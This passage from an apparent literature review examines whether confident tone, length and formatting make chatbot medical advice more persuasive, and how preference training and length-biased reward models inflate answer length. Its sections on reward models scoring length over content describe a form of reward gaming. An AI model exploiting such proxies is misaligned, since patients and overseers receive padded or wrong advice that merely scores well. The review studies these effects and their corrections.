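*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) had a more reassuring result. In August 2025, the researchers asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and fever in children. The chatbot's advice was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate, by far the largest difference associated with any factor in the analysis. Age, gender, self-rated health literacy and experience with chatbots had no significant association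 with trust.

Even so, a sizeable minority believed some of the wrong advice.

| Wrong advice about | Intended tone | How confident it sounded (out of 7) | Would follow it (out of 7) | Thought it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | 4.27 | 3.71 | 35.7% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 3.92 | 3.75 | 27.0% |
| Rash | Confident | 4.00 | 2.87 | 21.7% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 4.04 | 2.54 | 17.4% |
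| Heartburn | Confident | 4.00 | 2.44 | 11.3% |

More people believed the two tentative answers than any of the three confident ones, the opposite of what would be expected if a confident tone made wrong advice more convincing. Differences in plausibility may explain this. The tentative headache answer called the problem "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water, which sounds reasonable. The confident heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", which is sweeping enough to raise doubts. However, the five answers concern different illnesses, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of tone from that of plausibility.

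Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone had little influence, but their study barely tested its effect. Averaged over all 15 conversations, participants rated the answers meant to sound confident at 4.9 out of 7 for confidence, and those meant to sound tentative at 5.0. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check in advance whether the tones differed, and they left tone out of their statistical model of trust.

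The researchers also did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, so they could not isolate the effect of any of them. No clinician reviewed their judgments about which advice was accurate. Everyone saw the conversations in the same order, so people may have become more suspicious or more tired as they went along. The study does show that lay readers often notice bad advice about familiar problems. They might do much worse with the paracetamol answer, whose error is a single number that most people don't know.

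### Hedges, highlights and disclaimers

The best evidence on tone in medical answers comes from an earlier experiment with the same lead researcher as the work on Theta. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered hard yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. One of these three saw answers without hedges, another saw answers that sometimes had first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…"), and the third saw answers that sometimes had impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but…").

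First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. People who saw these hedges also gave more correct answers than those who saw none. An unplanned analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these effects could have been due to chance.

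The researchers inserted the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether a particular answer was correct. The gain in accuracy is therefore surprising, but a plausible explanation is that participants could use other sources, and seeing "I'm not sure" gave them a reason to do so. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment could add only their own knowledge, which may be why better calibration did not help them answer the questions.

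An earlier paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), found that people relied heavily on language models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. The models rarely expressed doubt unless prompted. When the researchers asked them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The paper also found that raters in preference-training data were biased against uncertain wording. If so, raters tend to mark down the kind of phrase that helped people in the medical experiment.

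More detailed signals of uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The text of each answer was the same for everybody, but the researchers randomly assigned people to see no uncertainty display or one of three others:

- **A single score** for the whole answer, shown as a bar.
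- **A diagram of the reasoning**, with separate scores for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.
- **Highlighted words**, with darker red where the model had given a word a lower probability.

Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less of their own checking, such as searching the web. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

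Highlighting may have this effect because people assume the unmarked words are safe. But a low score for a word means only that the model might have produced a different word, which often has little to do with whether the statement is true. A model could give "tablets" a low score because "pills" was also likely, and give a wrong dose a very high score.

The evidence on disclaimers is mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced over-trust. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion varied by conversation, from 50.4% to 88.7% after advice with a disclaimer and from 40.9% to about 88% after advice without one. The highest figure with a disclaimer was for the wrong heartburn advice, which most people had already recognised as wrong, so the disclaimer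 may have added little. The disclaimers also ranged from a stock phrase about professional advice to an instruction to call an ambulance.

### Authority without stated certainty

An answer can also seem authoritative because of who appears to be giving it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment in which community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, used chatbots with different personas. The workers followed 84.7% of correct advice and 58.7% of incorrect advice in clear-cut cases. With a chatbot that had the authoritative tone of a health department, they followed 90.5% of correct advice but only 9.1% of incorrect advice.

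The researchers think the official tone interrupted the workers' routine and made them think. The drop was statistically significant, but 9.1% could be one answer out of eleven, so it may rest on very few decisions. Health workers can also check advice against their training, which most patients cannot do.

For some patients, how authoritative advice seems depends on what it recommends. In interviews for *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared a chatbot's manner with their own doctors'. Many expected a consultation to end in treatment, and repeatedly took advice to rest as a failure to act. An accurate answer that recommends no drug could therefore seem less authoritative to them than an inaccurate one that prescribes one, however confidently each is worded.

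The sound of an assistant's voice seems to matter less than the content of its advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) compares human-like and machine-like voices in a system that commented on people's guesses at a diagnosis. Whether or not the system was right, people became more confident in their guess when it agreed, and many changed their minds when it disagreed. The type of voice did not account for the effect.

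### Length compared with tone

There is stronger evidence for an effect of tone than of length, if tone means an explicit statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found this effect with all three models, and the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that first-person doubt changed what people did with medical answers. The signals that didn't work were mostly easier to miss or misread, such as a passing "probably", an impersonal hedge or shading on single words. There is little evidence that an official persona or a human-like voice makes wrong medical advice more convincing.

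The best evidence on length is that longer explanations made people more confident in answers to general questions without helping them find the errors. Patients may well react the same way, since they also often lack the knowledge to check. But none of these experiments lengthened a wrong medical answer while keeping its claims the same, and research on two-sided arguments and self-contradictions suggests that some kinds of extra text make readers more careful. In the paracetamol example, the flat assurance that twelve tablets are safe is therefore a better-documented risk than the length of the explanation around it.

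## When people compare medical answers, do they choose the more accurate one?

Most experiments on trust showed people one answer at a time, whereas preference training relies on comparisons. Seeing two answers together can expose an error. A rater who would have accepted an answer allowing twelve paracetamol tablets a day may look up the limit after reading another that gives it as eight. The largest study of clinicians suggests that they nearly always choose the more accurate answer when they think the two differ in accuracy. But in more than a third of comparisons they see no such difference, and they choose based on other features of the answers.

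### Chatbot answers against doctors' forum replies

The best-known early comparison is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 random questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer medical questions, and put each one to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared ChatGPT's answer to each question with a doctor's, without knowing which was which. The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, and rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good in quality, against 22.1% of the doctors'.

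The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Nobody rated accuracy separately, so the evaluators considered it only as part of quality and overall preference. The evaluators also co-wrote the paper.

In one of the published examples, all three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply to a physician's, although the physician's had the higher average quality score (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33). With three evaluators, that gap is a single point in total, so at least one of them chose the reply they had scored lower. The question came from a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared in the next 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list in a much longer reply that also explained concussion and advised rest. For a question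 about a lingering cough, two of the three evaluators chose the physician's reply, although ChatGPT's scored slightly higher on quality.

The obvious objection is that the study didn't separate length from effort. Doctors who answer strangers for free have a good reason to be brief, unlike ChatGPT. The evaluators may have liked the chatbot's length, its content or the impression of effort. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physician replies of above-median length, preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%, and against the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. This doesn't fully remove the difference in length, because the longest quarter of physician replies started at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168.

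Two later studies each addressed half of the problem. In one, researchers asked three chatbots to answer cancer questions from the same forum in no more than 125 words, the average length of the physicians' answers. Cancer specialists still rated all three chatbots higher than the physicians on quality, including medical accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots deemed ‘empathetic’ to cancer patients*. Chen, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist that they set the limit because verbosity might distort the comparison. Chen also said that the physicians' apparent effort varied widely, so the limit did not remove the difference in effort.

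*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with answers that doctors had clearly put effort into. The 263 questions and the doctors' answers came from a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, written mainly by specialists. Three doctors and three patients preferred ChatGPT's answers in 48.4% of 1,578 choices, which is no different from chance. They rated the two sets of answers as equally accurate (4.12 and 4.11 out of 5), although the three doctors tended to favour the specialists' answers on accuracy. ChatGPT's answers scored higher on completeness (4.21 against 3.88), but they weren't chosen more often.

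The disease, language and evaluators all differ from those in the Reddit study, so the drop from 78.6% to 48.4% doesn't measure the effect of putting more effort into the competing answers. Still, it suggests that much of ChatGPT's original lead came from being compared with hastily written answers.

### What the replication and the meta-analysis add

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the Reddit comparison with lay raters. They showed each of 1,454 US adults one of 65 questions from the original study, with either the physician's reply or ChatGPT's, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies higher on quality, empathy and trust, whether they believed a physician or a chatbot had written them.

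Ruben and colleagues also had trained coders describe the replies without knowing their source. The replies differed most in how rushed they seemed, with physicians' replies averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT's 1.11. Both used about the same amount of jargon. These results fit the objection about effort, but they provide little evidence about accuracy, which nobody checked, and the participants never compared two answers.

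In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, laypeople were also more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' (3.96 against 3.05). The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254. Laypeople were more satisfied with longer clinician replies, but the length of AI replies made no clear difference. People may therefore dislike a curt reply more than they like a very long one.

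The meta-analysis by Richter and colleagues pools ratings of empathy, so it supports chatbots' medical answers less strongly than it might appear to. Across four studies, evaluators rated language models' answers about one standard deviation more empathetic than physicians' (1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). The studies varied a great deal, and the one on bowel disease found almost no difference.

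Evaluators did not always prefer the more empathetic answers either. In one of the four studies, on questions from autistic patients in China, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but evaluators chose the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%. In another, from Germany, patients found ChatGPT's answers more useful than experts' answers, and physicians also rated them more correct (4.51 out of 5, against 3.55), so the patients were not favouring less accurate answers. However, they failed to notice which answers the physicians considered potentially harmful.

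Expert evaluators noticed when the chatbot's content was plainly worse. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports on complicated questions about drugs, sent in mostly by physicians. The evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers well below physicians' for quality of information, and found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers.

### When clinicians both choose and score

None of these studies shows how often people prefer an answer that they themselves consider less accurate. Elhassan and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, had the data to find out. Their August 2026 paper, *Preferred, Not Safer*, draws on 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries compared the answers on a platform called MOOVE, without knowing which model wrote each one. The same clinicians also scored the answers against a rubric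 from −2 to +2, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful problem.

The researchers calculated two rates for each criterion. The contradiction rate is the share of votes in which the clinician scored the chosen answer lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which the clinician scored the chosen answer lower than or equal to the rejected one.

In the toothache example, preference and accuracy agree if a clinician spots the overdose in the 300-word answer, gives it −2 for accuracy and chooses the three-line answer. They contradict each other if the clinician spots the overdose but prefers the long answer because it explains more. A clinician who misses the overdose might give both answers +2 and pick the long one, which counts as a tie.

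For accuracy, the contradiction rate was 2.1% and the non-informativeness rate 39.0%. Subtracting one from the other gives the ties, and the remaining votes went to the answer with the higher score:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Tie | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |
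| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, but these figures support a narrower claim. When clinicians gave the two answers different accuracy scores, they chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time (61.0 out of 63.1). The figure for harmlessness is 93%. When the scores tie, choosing either answer doesn't contradict them. If both answers give the right dose, for example, it does no harm to pick the clearer one. A five-point scale will also produce many ties even when raters are careful. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer didn't score higher on any of the criteria.

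So these votes look much more like a weak signal of accuracy than a preference for inaccurate answers. A weak signal can still cause problems in training, because a reward model also learns from the tied votes.

The 97% figure may also be too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician who liked an answer may have marked it up for accuracy too. Length could have influenced the scores. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, an October 2026 test on hip replacement, found that longer answers had much higher odds of a better accuracy rating. The researchers could not tell whether length caused the higher ratings, and could not rule out that it influenced the assessors' view of how comprehensive an answer was.

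More seriously, neither rate reveals errors that the clinician missed. A clinician who believes the twelve-tablet answer may prefer it and score it as more accurate, and the vote then counts as agreement between preference and accuracy. Independent fact-checking would catch this, but the accuracy scores are the clinicians' own judgements, and clinicians agreed with each other less about accuracy than about most other criteria. The rates also cover only the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the total.

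### What else predicts the choice

To see what sways clinicians besides accuracy and safety, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each vote from three groups of features. The first was the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The second, which the researchers call the surface signal, combined an answer's length with the clinicians' ratings of its clarity and completeness. The third was whether the answer refused to help or told the user to seek more urgent care.

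They measured how well each group predicted the votes with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model ÷ log-likelihood of guessing)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices clinicians made. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the features predict no better than a coin toss, and 1 means they predict every vote with certainty. Because a coin toss gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to a clinician's choice is 0.5 raised to the power of 1 − pseudo-R².

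| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper turns the first three values into shares, 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface features, and concludes that surface features slightly outweigh safety. But the two groups overlap heavily. Their values add up to 1.139, while all the features together reach 0.731. Adding surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raises the value by about 0.18, and adding accuracy and harmlessness to surface features raises it by about 0.14. Most of the predictive power is common to both groups, presumably because clinicians tend to find the same answers accurate, clear and complete.

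Calling completeness "surface" is also misleading, because leaving out a warning can make an answer unsafe. Elhassan and colleagues do not report how well length alone predicts votes, so we can't conclude from their result that clinicians care about length as much as accuracy.

They do report that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, which they interpret as a bias towards verbosity. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, found the same tendency but were more cautious about the cause. On their platform, clinicians enter their own questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Over 1,571 votes, the median preferred answer had 4,386 characters, 15% more than the median rejected answer, which had 3,804.

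After adjustment for formatting, citations and each model's overall strength, length no longer had a statistically significant effect on which answer won. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. Length may still matter, because the confidence interval includes a modest effect, and if a model always writes long answers, the adjustment may count the benefit of length as part of the model's strength.

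Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of the votes. They mentioned depth and detail in about a third of those reasons and accuracy in about a fifth. Accuracy may still matter to them as much as detail, since they can't use it to choose between two answers that both seem right. One clinician complained that an answer was unwieldy and asked for a brief one.

Perhaps more worrying, clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair, but two answers of typical length total roughly 1,300 words and take about five minutes to read. Many clinicians must have skimmed, and a skimming reader can easily miss a single wrong number. Wu and colleagues had no independent check of correctness, and they acknowledge that persuasive wrong answers could win too often.

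### Failure rates and the safety-adjusted ranking

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians gave a failing accuracy score (−1 or −2) to 24% of short answers and 50% of long ones. They failed 23% of short answers and 50% of long ones on harmlessness.

The analysis does not show that length doubled the number of errors, because it did not compare long and short answers to the same question, and the long answers may have been given to harder cases. Accuracy failures also rose with the length of the question, from 24% of answers to short case descriptions to 39% of answers to long ones. The figures for answer length are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In its main results, no model failed on harmlessness in more than 18.0% of ratings, so an average across all the models could not reach even the 23% given for short answers. The analysis of length probably covers a different set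 of ratings.

Comparisons between whole models have similar problems. Elhassan and colleagues point out that the most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for the more conservative Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini came second in preference, and the two models' Bradley-Terry scores, 0.82 and 0.73, imply that GPT-OSS would win about 52% of comparisons between them. So clinicians liked the two models almost equally, although GPT-OSS failed far more often. This is good evidence that a preference ranking can hide a difference in safety, but not that clinicians reject safer models.

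The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the twelve models in its main table is close to zero.

The models also did not all face the same tasks. Some answered questions about images, including electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and clinicians gave failing accuracy scores to 86.9% of the answers on ECGs. The five models with results for these images failed on accuracy in 26% to 42% of all their ratings, compared with at most 18.4% for each of the other seven.

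A preference score compares a model with a rival on the same question, while a failure rate depends on which questions the model was given. A model that was mostly given ECGs to read could win most of its comparisons and still fail often. Rankings by preference and by failure rate could therefore disagree even if clinicians always chose the more accurate answer.

As a remedy, the researchers propose a safety-adjusted ranking. They reversed a clinician's vote whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model. Several conservative AI models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down.

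The method is simple and uses information that a plain leaderboard leaves out, but it would reverse at most about 6% of votes if the contradiction rates in the complete data hold elsewhere. It leaves ties as they were, so length or formatting can still decide them, and it cannot correct a vote when the clinician overlooked the error. It also does not remove the differences between the models' tasks, which is why Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the new order as a definitive safety ranking.

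### Preferring advice that seems concise

People can also prefer less helpful advice without preferring longer advice. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 general-knowledge claims were true. Participants could ask for advice before giving a final answer. The advice came in eight styles, such as a direct statement of the key evidence, a step-by-step explanation or a question for the participant. Participants learned after each claim whether they had been right, and ranked the styles at the end.

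Participants most preferred what the researchers call alternative framing, a style that surrounds the relevant fact with related but distracting details. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points, and the direct statement also clearly improved it, but participants ranked both in the middle. They said they wanted advice to be short and simple, and one praised alternative framing as quick and uncomplicated.

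These preferences suggest that people don't always favour longer advice, although the favourite style wasn't the shortest. Its distracting details could make it longer than the direct statement, so participants may have liked it because it felt easy to read. Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Each style had its own fixed set of only five claims, so some styles may have done better because their claims were easier to judge with a hint. Participants were also rating help with trivia, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them. They might want more detail about a drug they were about to take.

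## Does preference training make answers longer?

Preference training often, but not always, makes answers longer. In one recent experiment, it doubled their length. Developers have found several ways to limit this growth. The evidence comes from general conversation, technical questions, mathematics and similar material, and none of the experiments trained an assistant on comparisons of medical answers.

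### How a length bonus can outweigh content

Suppose a reward model's score has two parts, one for content and one for length. In the paracetamol example, the 300-word answer scores 0.5 lower than the three-line one for content, because the reward model has picked up some sign that the dose is wrong. But its 250 or so extra words earn it a bonus of 1.0, which puts it ahead overall:

reward gap = −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5

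P(long answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62

The long answer wins 62% of comparisons, but it would win 38% if judged on content alone. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write long answers. If the drift penalty β is small, the assistant can end up writing them almost every time, even though their advantage in the comparisons is modest.

An assistant also isn't limited to two answers, and it can nearly always add another sentence. Suppose each extra word earns the same bonus (1.0 for 250 words is 0.004 per word) and content doesn't depend on length. If the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, reweighting them by exp(r/β), with β at 0.1, gives another bell curve of the same width and a higher average:

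increase = bonus per word × (standard deviation)² ÷ β = 0.004 × 2,500 ÷ 0.1 = 100 words

The new average is 300 words, longer than about 98% of the starting model's answers. Halving β would double the increase. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, and a real bonus may shrink as answers get longer.

### The 2023 experiments

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect with a small Llama model and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains assistant conversations with computer-generated preferences.

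| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before preference training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
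| Win rate against the starting model, RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Before RLHF, the WebGPT model answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, its answer was seven sentences long and covered safety, medical conditions and medication, with the conclusion that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

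To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands by length and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. More of the gain on Stack came from other features, possibly because its answers were already close to the experiment's length limit.

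The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/target − 1|, which depends only on an answer's length and is highest at the target length. In comparisons judged by LLMs, assistants trained with this formula beat the starting model about as often as assistants trained with a real reward model did.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be partly due to the judges liking longer answers. But the WebGPT assistant trained on length alone won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 48% with an average of 141 tokens. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the assistant had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. The result is therefore better evidence about the reward models, which did no better than a formula that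 ignores content, than about the judges.

Whether answers get longer also depends on what raters are asked to judge. The same researchers trained a reward model on comparisons of harmlessness. It gave somewhat lower scores to longer answers, and RLHF with it did not lengthen answers. The researchers point out that refusals are often short and harmless.

### Why a small bias in the data can grow

Raters preferred the longer answer least often in WebGPT, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. So the bias must have grown while the reward model was being trained, before the assistant's training began.

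Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked each comparison during training. Most rankings stayed close to 50–50, which suggests that the models learned little about why raters had made most of their choices. Most of the confident rankings favored the longer answer, and so did most of the confident mistakes. Reward models seem to rely on length when better reasons are hard to learn. That could easily happen in medicine, where a right dose and a wrong one may differ by a single word, and where clinicians' votes often reflect no difference in accuracy.

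Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that some reward models depend very little on the question. They trained six reward models on a public set of human comparisons, then replaced each question with a random one or with the words "empty prompt". The models still picked the same answer in at least 85% of cases. Their agreement with the human raters stayed at around 60%, about the same as always choosing the longer answer would have achieved. A reward model like this can't detect whether an answer about paracetamol addresses the patient's question.

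### The same effect without a reward model

DPO can lengthen answers too. If the preferred answers are usually longer, making them more likely can teach the assistant to write more.

DPO also favours length through its reward formula. The logarithm in that formula is a sum with one term per token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the reward of a 50-token answer rises by 0.50β and that of a 400-token answer by 3.98β. When the preferred answer is long, training can therefore raise its reward well above the other answer's by making each token only slightly more likely.

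DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets in the 2023 experiments, though less than RLHF did. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO training on newer human comparisons also lengthened answers, by an average of 96 tokens for a very small model and 68 for a model with 8 billion parameters. SamPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for the number of tokens, lengthened them even more. The raters' choices therefore probably contributed more to the added length in that experiment than DPO's sum over tokens did.

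Some incidental evidence also comes from Tülu 3, the assistant whose developers published its intermediate versions. For a study of writing style, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked a small Tülu model to write research papers of about 6,400 words. For one set of topics, its papers averaged 1,296 words before DPO and 1,551 after. Both averages were far below the requested length, so the extra words brought the model closer to what the user wanted. When the two versions revised their papers, the DPO version no longer wrote more.

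### Newer models do not all favour length

Preference training can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning against a reward model about doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a general chat test.

But some recent reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer of about 171 words, a wordy correct answer of about 477 and an incorrect answer of about 184. A reward model with no length bias would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy. The oldest model did so more often when the correct answer was wordy, but several newer ones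 did so less often, sometimes ranking the shorter incorrect answer above the wordy correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Padding in a mathematical solution is unusually easy to recognise as useless. On a broader set of prompts, one of the reward models that penalised wordiness in mathematics still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.27), perhaps because they were better. Answers have become shorter across recent OpenAI models, though training on rubric rewards can make answers longer.

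### What corrections achieve and what they cost

The simplest correction subtracts points for length. Another balances the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried both. The length penalty often stopped the reward from improving. Balancing worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter than before preference training and LLM judges preferred them to those from standard RLHF. But on WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

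Some questions need a long answer, so length isn't always bias. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts requests to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where people tend to want detail, with specific questions such as what makes garlic spicy. By the same logic, a patient who asks how paracetamol works may want several paragraphs, while one who asks for the daily limit probably doesn't.

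Their reward model produces separate scores for quality and length, and a third component weights the length score according to the question. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to about zero, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.2%. Answers averaged 198 tokens before RLHF, 228 after RLHF with this reward model, and 261 after RLHF with an ordinary one. GPT-4o rated the new assistant's answers better in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary assistant's better in 28%.

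The method also raised the error rate on comparisons that the researchers call length-sensitive from 19% to 30%, while lowering it on the others from 64% to 47%. But the researchers sorted the comparisons by which answer was longer, not by what the question called for, so some of the new errors may be cases where the raters were wrong to choose the longer answer. Results from forum questions on academia, cooking, baking and law support the method better. It gave length more weight on the topics where people's ratings rose more strongly with length.

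Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate the effects of length and content by rewriting answers. They took about 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o mini write shorter or longer versions with the same meaning. In 47% of the comparisons, a reward model usually changed its choice when only the length changed. This rate doesn't apply to preference data in general, because they excluded every comparison in which the shorter answer was preferred.

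They used these cases to build new training pairs. If the reward model preferred a long answer to a short one, but preferred the short one once GPT-4o mini had condensed the long one, they added a pair that ranks the short answer above the condensed one. They also added pairs of equally long answers that rank the original above a version with worse content.

An assistant trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the original, length-biased model, and the win rate against Llama 2 rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. However, training with the original model had not made answers longer, so a length-biased reward model doesn't always make an assistant wordier.

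The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 71.8% to 49.1% after the correction, no better than chance. On a harder test, the paper reports that the average rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the original model's five category scores average 29.3%. The correction clearly shortened answers, but there is much less evidence that it improved the reward model's ability to recognise good content.

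These methods reduce length bias without examining how reward changes with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly.

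A bias of this shape would reward an assistant for expanding a sentence into a paragraph, but hardly at all for expanding a paragraph to 300 words, so it can't explain every long chatbot answer. The shape may also be specific to the data, which were mostly short replies, and Qwen3-8B's answers kept growing well past 1,000 tokens.

To correct the bias, Zhao and colleagues retrained the reward model to match human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They then used it to label comparisons for DPO. Average answer length fell from 254 to 174 tokens with one base model and from 267 to 189 with another, and win rates improved for both. For the first model, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on comparisons where the shorter answer had won, but fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where the longer answer had won.

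The researchers don't count that fall as a loss of ability, because a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the second group. That is fair, but raters must have chosen some of those longer answers for good reasons, such as an added warning. The corrected model may now miss some of them.

Cai and colleagues trained reward models to treat length as an instruction. They paired each answer with two versions of the same question, one with a length limit. The reward model learned to score the answer lower when it broke the limit and higher when it kept to it. On comparisons rewritten to remove the advantage of longer answers, the reward models' accuracy rose from 54–61% to 70–73%. One model trained with a DPO version of the method gave answers averaging 208 tokens, compared with 517 under ordinary DPO, and its answers won more often. The method roughly doubles the number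 of training comparisons, and they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Answers can improve without getting much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes a method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on the chat test from 77.2 to 92.8, while average length rose only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens.

These corrections are hard to evaluate when the judge may also give longer answers higher scores. In the larger-model experiment in *BA-DPO*, an LLM judge ranked the methods in order of answer length, longest first. The proposed correction scored 6.1 and ordinary DPO 6.5, which could mean that the shorter answers were worse or that the judge scored answers higher for being longer.

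### Confident wording and formatting

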